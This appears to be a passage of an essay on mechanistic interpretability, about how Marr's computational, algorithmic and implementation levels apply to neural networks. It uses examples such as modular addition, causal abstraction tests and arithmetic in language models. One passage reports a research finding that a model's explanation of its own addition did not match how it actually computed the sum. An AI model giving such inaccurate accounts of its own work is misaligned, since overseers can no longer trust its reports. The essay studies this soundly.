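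Méloux and colleagues looked for ambiguity more systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used logical functions and networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and tried the two main strategies for finding one. The first is to isolate a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. The second is to start with a candidate procedure and search the activations for a place where it might be running.

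Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had more than one interpretation. Several procedures passed the swap tests, and one procedure could pass them in different parts of the same network. Larger networks have far more possible circuits, so there is little reason to expect the ambiguity to disappear in them, although nobody can check this by listing all the candidates.

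*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes three idealised versions of the addition networks, one built from cosine waves, one from square waves and one from both. A square wave jumps between two values instead of rising and falling smoothly. All three networks almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. A researcher therefore can't tell from a very wide network's accuracy which kind of wave it uses, and has to look at the neurons.

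### How much freedom to allow the mapping

The results of a swap also depend on the mapping between the procedure and the network. Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to a set of directions in the activations. A linear map can read the cosine and sine of an angle, using one direction for each, even though the numbers themselves lie on a circle.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

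If the map is complicated enough, the test can succeed even when the network doesn't run the proposed procedure. Suppose a network stores 3 and 6 separately and hasn't added them. As long as different inputs produce different activations, the map can recover the 3 and the 6, add them, and label the result "sum". It can then swap the sum by finding an activation that produces the desired output. The test will succeed even though the map did the addition. Probes have the same problem, but an investigator might trust this test more because it intervenes on the network.

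Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with language models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. But with a flexible enough map, 100% of the swaps came out as the algorithm proposed for the task predicted.

Insisting on linear maps, the obvious remedy, assumes that networks encode information linearly. If a network doesn't, a linear map could miss the procedure it runs. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to accept for the sake of a more accurate match.

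*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly answers this worry. The worry is real, since small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have used clearly non-linear codes, but the paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly. On this view, the map and the interventions that should count as evidence have to be chosen together, guided by an account of what it means to represent something.

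An untrained network is a useful control here, as it is for probes. If the same kind of map also succeeds on random weights, its success on the trained network is no evidence that the network runs the procedure. This control doesn't prove that the procedure is right, but it can show when the map is performing the computation credited to the network.

### Proofs and comparisons between networks

Using a proposed procedure to shorten a proof of the network's accuracy can also provide evidence for the procedure. Running all 12,769 pairs proves whether a network adds correctly modulo 113 and requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to rely on claims about how the network works, such as which directions carry the five frequencies. If the claims are wrong or leave too much out, the proof will guarantee only a low accuracy or none.

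*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used proposed procedures to prove performance guarantees for small networks, and found that shorter proofs both needed and provided more understanding of the network. Much shorter proofs guaranteed nothing unless they used the proposed procedure. Even then, they recovered only some of the lost guarantee, partly because small unexplained errors added up from step to step.

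*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* used the same method to check its account of the shuffling networks. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed turned out not to fit the account. Because the proofs can fail when a network doesn't fit the account, they are a more useful test than another good fit would be.

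In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share a procedure without first specifying it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or of the other network. If the two networks share a procedure, the variant and the other network should each be the closer match about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

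To test the method, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose procedures they already knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the procedures sort the list and two count its contents. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

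They then studied how models complete sentences with the right name, a task for which earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were more similar to particular GPT-2 models than expected, and the researchers aren't sure why.

This doesn't require choosing among rival descriptions of one network, so it avoids part of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found. If it worked on the addition networks, it could help settle whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. But it compares activations through linear maps, so the dilemma about mappings still applies, and it depends on the investigator having correctly identified which parts of a network don't matter. A high score also doesn't identify the shared procedure.

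### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and researchers who study their internals have often found something less tidy than a single procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues traced how several open models, including GPT-J and Llama 3, answer short arithmetic questions. They found a small set of neurons that each follow a simple rule. One might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when dividing the answer by a particular number leaves a certain remainder. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and together these neurons account for most of the model's accuracy on such questions. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

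Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimates the total, and another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrowed the total to between 88 and 97, 95 would be the only number in that range with the right last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, so a model's own account of its procedure is poor evidence of what it did.

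In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J and two other models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that rises as the numbers get larger, and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm.

The two accounts of GPT-J may differ less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to answers with a particular remainder could be one of many separate rules, or it could be reading one frequency of a trigonometric procedure, so a list of such neurons fits either account. Swapping one frequency and leaving the others alone would be a better test, because the trigonometric procedure predicts a particular wrong answer that a loose collection of rules does not.

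## Where the two kinds of explanation run together

An investigator testing a procedure has to know which of her claims are about the procedure and which are only about the function it computes. This is easy enough for a cash register, but researchers may read the same sentence about a trained network differently. One may take it as a claim about what the network does and another as a claim about how the network does it, and sometimes both are right.

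### A part's function is a step for the whole

A language model should complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Griffiths and colleagues describe a circuit that earlier researchers found for this task. Some of its attention heads detect the name that occurs twice and others suppress it, which leaves "Mary" as the most likely next word.

"These heads find the repeated name" is a computational-level claim about the heads, because it describes their input and output but not how they compute one from the other. As a claim about the whole model it is algorithmic, because finding the repeated name is one step in how the model produces "Mary". A model could produce the same answer without that step, for instance by looking for the name that occurs only once.

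Some components can be described at all three levels. An induction head copies from earlier in the text, so if "Mary Smith" has already appeared, the head makes "Smith" more likely after the next "Mary". At the computational level, copying is the head's function, and at the algorithmic level it is a step in the circuit for the John and Mary sentence. Ku and colleagues list induction heads at the implementation level, as parts of the machinery behind in-context learning.

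Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, point out that Marr gave computational-level accounts of the components of vision, but not of vision as a whole. For example, he described the retina as measuring how the brightness at each point differs from that of its surroundings, and how this changes over time. One such measure adds the brightness of a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice its own. In a row of points with brightness 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, the result is 4 and −4 on the two sides of the edge and 0 within each flat stretch. This measurement is what the retina does, but it is an early step in vision as a whole. Cooper and Peebles add that dividing a system into parts already goes beyond the computational level, because it imposes an order of processing and a set of intermediate results.

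It is harder to explain why a part does what it does. The training loss scores only the network's final output, so what counts as a good output from one part depends on the others. One of the procedures for addition modulo 7 computed 3(*a* + *b*) and then multiplied by 5. A part that outputs 6 for 3 + 6 is working correctly if a later part multiplies by 5 to get 2, but not if the network gives 6 as its answer. Cooper and Peebles similarly argue that nobody can explain why human working memory does what it does without first explaining why the mind has a working memory at all.

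We can still distinguish the two levels here as long as we specify which system each claim is about, the model or its heads. If someone replaced the heads with others that found the repeated name differently, the claim about the model's steps would still be true, but a claim about how the original heads worked would not be true of the new ones.

The distinction between computational-level and algorithmic-level explanations is harder to apply when a system's parts interact. Cooper and Peebles note that Marr's stages of vision form a chain, each with a self-contained job, whereas reasoning seems to depend on subsystems that constantly affect one another. In a language model, later attention heads can partly compensate when an earlier one is removed, so a head may not have a single function to describe.

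### When the ideal is itself a procedure

The ideal solution is normally a function, and any procedure that computes it is as good as any other. Resource-rational analysis drops this assumption. Lieder (2020), drawing on earlier work in AI, redefines rationality as thinking with the strategies that make the best possible use of limited time and computation. If *U*(*s*) is the average reward for the answers that strategy *s* gives, and *C*(*s*) is the average cost of running it, the ideal is the strategy that maximises

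*U*(*s*) − *C*(*s*)

among those the system can run. The reward depends only on the answers, but the cost depends on the steps.

Suppose a correct sum earns 1 point and loses 0.01 for every step taken. Adding 15 to 27 by counting up takes 15 steps and scores 0.85. Column addition takes three steps, one for each column and one for the carry, and scores 0.97. For 27 + 1, counting up takes one step and scores 0.99, while column addition takes two and scores 0.98. If we ignore the steps needed to choose between the methods, the best strategy is to count up when adding very small numbers and use columns for the rest. Without the deduction for steps, both methods would score 1 on every sum, and the analysis would give no reason to prefer either. Because of the deduction, the ideal strategy specifies steps and even predicts response times, which Cooper and Peebles say a purely computational account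 can't do.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the problem that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation. Some researchers narrow the possibilities by assuming that the mind is rational, others by assuming limits on what it can do, and resource-rational analysis assumes both. Ku and colleagues accept that this makes the computational and algorithmic levels less distinct, because it applies optimisation to the choice of algorithm.

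A weaker distinction between the two kinds of explanation remains. Counting up is the best strategy for very small numbers, given the resources each strategy uses. This is a mathematical result, and it would be true even if nobody added that way. The claim that people do count up for very small numbers needs evidence. But the best strategy is no longer independent of the other levels, because the resources each strategy uses depend on the machine. If the machine could look up any sum in a table in one step, the best strategy would be to look up every sum instead of calculating it.

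A resource-rational ideal may also specify very little of the procedure. Ku and colleagues cite work that uses this approach to decide how many extra tokens a language model should generate before answering. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with no reasoning, 80% after 100 tokens and 85% after 200, and the penalty for every 100 tokens is 10 percentage points. The net scores are 60, 70 and 65, so the model should stop after 100 tokens. This determines when to stop reasoning but not what the reasoning should contain.

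The main danger is that a theorist will choose the limits to fit the behaviour. Cooper and Peebles describe a 2003 study by Cooper, Yule and Fox in which people learned to diagnose simulated patients by asking about their symptoms. The study compared a Bayesian model, an associative model and a hypothesis-testing model. With suitable extra assumptions, all three reproduced the main results. The Bayesian model needed low starting probabilities and a confirmation bias. The associative model needed negative starting associations and some noise, and the hypothesis-testing model needed a confirmation bias and memory that faded.

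The limits should therefore come from independent evidence, which is easier to get for a network than for a person. An investigator can count a network's layers and attention heads. Piotrowski and colleagues, for example, started from the known limits of an attention layer.

### How abstract an algorithm can be

According to McCracken and colleagues, a network does modular addition by picking out several approximate cosets that contain the answer and combining them. They call this account a "universal abstract algorithm" in the title of their paper, but in an appendix they call it a computational-level solution in Marr's sense.

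They define an abstract algorithm as a template that specifies the steps but leaves the details open. Their example is breadth-first search, a way of exploring a map of connected points. It visits all the neighbours of the starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Programmers can store the list of points still to visit in various ways without changing the algorithm. The template still excludes some procedures, such as depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another, even though both searches eventually visit every reachable point.

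The same test works for modular addition. An investigator can ask whether the claim could be false of a network that gives every right answer.

| Claim about a network that adds perfectly modulo 59 | A perfect adder that would make it false |
|---|---|
| It adds modulo 59 | None |
| It combines several approximate cosets | One that looks up every pair in a table |
| It averages the two numbers' positions on each circle | One that adds their angles |
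| Its tenth unit follows a wave at frequency 5 | One with the same units in a different order |

The claim about cosets is algorithmic because it is false of some networks that add perfectly, though it is more general than the claim about averaging. The claim about the tenth unit belongs to the implementation level.

The label in the appendix has some justification, because Marr's computational level covers the logic of a strategy as well as its goal, and the Chinese remainder theorem provides some of that logic by explaining why a few partial answers can identify a single number. However, the theorem is true whether or not any network uses it, so an investigator has to look inside a particular network to check that it works this way. McCracken and colleagues say that they apply Marr's levels only in retrospect, so their results don't depend on the label.

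Part of the confusion is about what the word "algorithm" describes. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, and point out that earlier researchers used it for what a single circuit does, often at one frequency. Two networks could therefore run the same algorithm in one sense but not the other.

Sampling is similarly abstract. Cooper and Peebles compare the claim that people sample from a posterior with the claims that problem-solving is a search and that learning is gradient descent. Many different algorithms fit each description. Someone who samples doesn't compute the whole posterior, but they could draw their samples in various ways, such as by recalling past cases that resemble the present one.

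### Weights as both program and machine

In an ordinary computer, the levels are easy to tell apart. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, matches the computational level to the program's specification, the algorithmic level to the program, and the implementation level to the hardware. A programmer can move the program to another machine or load a different program onto the same one. In a trained network, the weights both determine the steps and serve as the connections that carry them out, so there is no separate program to move.

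It isn't obvious which of Marr's levels the weights belong to. Ku and colleagues put weights, units and circuits at the implementation level, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) put studies of circuits there too. But weights are numbers that a chip stores, and the same weights can run on different chips, so someone could reasonably call the weights the program and the chip the hardware.

The chip a model runs on can even affect its answer. Computers round most fractions, so in a standard number format (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). If two tokens are almost tied, a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order could change which one the model scores higher.

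Ku and colleagues acknowledge that algorithm and implementation are hard to separate in networks. They are still distinct, because some changes to the weights leave the steps of the algorithm unchanged. For example, if the units in a layer are reordered along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network does the same calculations in different places. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Networks can also differ in more than the order of their units and still share a procedure, as many of Sun and Toneva's did.

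A more serious worry is that a network may have no procedure simpler than its weights. Suppose a network has memorised a random answer for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. Any complete account of its behaviour has to include all those answers, which take about 87,000 bits to store. For a network that adds the numbers, a short rule can replace the list. "It looks up the answer" is a true algorithmic-level claim about the memorising network, but nobody could use it to predict an answer without the table.

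Language models probably fall somewhere in between. Griffiths and colleagues report that circuits like the one for John and Mary often break when the wording changes slightly, although researchers have also found circuits that recur across tasks and languages. Griffiths and colleagues expect that networks do not simply implement traditional symbolic rules, but that such rules still help explain them. A short procedure might then correctly describe what a network does on some inputs, while the rest of its behaviour has no explanation much shorter than the weights. An investigator who describes that procedure separately from the weights should show that the description predicts what the network does on those inputs and how it responds to interventions.

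### Procedures that a model writes out

A language model can also run a procedure in its written reasoning. If someone asks it to add 27 and 15 step by step, it may write out the school method, including the carried 1. The sampler adds this text to the input, so the written carry can affect the next line. But the network runs at least one pass for each token, and within that pass it may add 7 and 5 by a different method. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, produced an explanation that described carrying the one when it had added by another method. "It carries the one" can therefore be true of a model's written working even when its network does something else in a single pass.

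A core engine is the procedure, if there is one, that drives a system's thinking at the most basic level. A convergent algorithm is a procedure that many different capable systems would discover and adopt because it works. Both differ from an optimal standard, which only measures how well a system could do and need not correspond to anything inside the system.

The brain may manipulate probabilities by nature, or it may work some other way and have learned to approximate Bayes' rule in one situation after another because doing so gives good forecasts. Some people, but not all, also learn the formula and apply it on paper. Good forecasts alone wouldn't distinguish these possibilities.

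"The model uses Bayes' rule" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that a single forward pass returns a nearly Bayesian forecast, as in amortised inference, or that the model writes out the formula and fills in the numbers.

A language model can behave very differently when it reasons in writing than when it answers in one pass, so written reasoning is more than a slower version of the same process. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which language models chose between gambles. With written reasoning, the models almost always chose the gamble with the highest expected value. Without it, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. For example, an 80% chance of $10 is worth $8 on average and a 10% chance of $50 is worth $5, but a model that compared only the prizes would choose the $50 gamble. Written reasoning made models worse at some other tasks, including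 learning artificial grammars, recognising faces and learning categories that have exceptions.

The distinction between the levels still holds if the investigator treats the network alone and the network with its written text as two systems. She can test whether the written steps matter by editing them. If she changes "carry 1" to "carry 0" and the model answers 32, its answer depends on the text. The correct answer, 42, is harder to interpret, because the model may have computed the sum some other way or may have corrected the mistake.

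It is harder to show that a procedure is convergent. Language models train on overlapping text that includes many explanations of carrying and of Bayes' rule, so if ten models all carry the one, they may have learned it from the same sources. The modular-addition networks are better evidence of convergence, because many of them learned to use sines and cosines although their training data contained no trigonometry.

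Training can also move the boundary between the two systems. If developers trained a model to give the answers it had reached through written reasoning, but without writing the reasoning out, it might learn to produce them in one forward pass. The written procedure would then be a poor guide to how the network computes the answers, because the network could have found a different method.

### Whether to keep the levels

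Both Ku et al. and Griffiths et al. keep Marr's levels. Griffiths et al. point out that a formalism doesn't belong to any one level. Logic, for example, can describe the right solution to a problem or serve as a hypothesis about the rules people follow when they reason. Behaviour that is consistent with logic therefore doesn't prove that the system is applying logical rules.

Griffiths and colleagues use this point to reinterpret an old argument about symbols. Critics of neural networks used to say only a system built on symbols could combine ideas freely or learn a rule from a few examples. Modern networks can do much of this, so these abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. But the networks learn these abilities from language, computer code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems, so grammar and logic still help describe the problem the networks solve.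 Griffiths and colleagues don't claim to know when a network counts as implementing a symbolic system, and say the question needs philosophical work as well as technical progress.

He et al. ask researchers to state the level of their main claim. Their example is a model that completes sentences grammatically. A computational-level claim says that the model can do this. An algorithmic-level claim says that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then chooses a matching verb. An implementation-level claim says that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number. Stating the level is good practice, but it isn't enough without naming the system, because those neurons could also have a computational-level explanation of their own.

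In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) considers the levels useful but calls them a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that doesn't completely hide the details beneath it. On this view, researchers usually have to choose where to draw the line between levels and argue for their choice. This seems right for the weights, which can reasonably count as either program or hardware. It is less convincing for modular addition, because whether a perfect adder could fail to use cosets has a definite answer, whichever level the claim is assigned to.

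Love would rather start from the algorithmic level and work outwards. He argues that computational-level theories have too few constraints, because a theorist whose prediction fails can change the assumed goal or environment until the ideal behaviour matches what was observed. Limiting the number of samples doesn't solve this, since the approximation keeps the original theory's arbitrary choices. He also argues that limited capacity explains only some of people's errors. In some tasks people do worse when they think harder, and the effects of ageing, brain injury and disease are unlikely to amount to drawing fewer samples.

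His alternative is to model the procedure, then compare the model upwards with ideal solutions and downwards with the brain. Mack, Preston and Love examined two theories of how people learn categories, which psychologists had debated for decades. One holds that people compare a new item with remembered examples, and the other that they compare it with a summary of the category. Both theories predicted people's choices very well, but brain activity was more consistent with the theory of remembered examples.

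Love thinks work of this kind removes the separation between the algorithmic and implementation levels. He suggests one could conclude that Marr's levels "have outlived their usefulness", but says they may still help researchers keep track of what sort of contribution their work makes.

Evidence about implementation can settle a question about procedure. Researchers used such evidence to tell the modular-addition networks apart when they couldn't do so by accuracy. But claims about implementation and claims about procedure are still different, even when they come from the same measurements. If a network's units were reordered, a claim about which unit does what would become false, while a claim about the steps the network follows would still be true.

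Love's method also needs procedures to test, and ideal solutions are one source of them. Piotrowski and colleagues got theirs by adapting the ideal belief update, while Nanda and colleagues found theirs by studying a network's weights. Both approaches have worked, so there is little reason to insist on starting at a particular level.

### Sorting a disputed claim

When people disagree about the level of a claim such as "this model does Bayesian inference", it usually helps to ask which system the claim describes, which inputs it covers, and which change to the network would make it false.

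The system being explained could be the training process, a single pass through the network, or the model together with its written reasoning, and explaining each requires different evidence. The inputs also matter, because a network can match ideal performance on draws from an urn and do much worse on anything else.

Suppose a claim is about a network forecasting draws from an urn in a single pass. If only a change in the forecasts could make the claim false, it is about the function the network computes and belongs to the computational level. If replacing the network's list of probabilities for possible urns with two counts would make it false without changing any forecast, it is algorithmic. If moving the same steps to different units would make it false, it is about implementation.

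| Claim | System | Inputs | What would make it false | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They find the repeated name" | A group of attention heads | Sentences in which one of two names occurs twice | The heads pick out a different name | Computational |
| "It finds the repeated name first" | The whole language model | The same sentences | The model looks directly for the name that occurs once | Algorithmic |
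| "It carries the one" | The model with its written reasoning | Sums it works out in steps | The written carry has no effect on the answer | Algorithmic |
| "Head 5 finds the repeated name" | The whole language model | Sentences in which one of two names occurs twice | A different head does the same job | Implementation |

Some claims do not depend on what would happen if the network were changed. One is that (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) is the ideal forecast for the urn, which depends only on the problem. Another is that a network gives this forecast because training rewarded accurate predictions, which depends on the network's history. If someone copied its weights by hand into a second network, the two would behave identically on every test, but only the first would have learned the forecast through training. Both claims belong to a computational-level explanation, and checking them requires the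 problem statement and the training record as well as the network.
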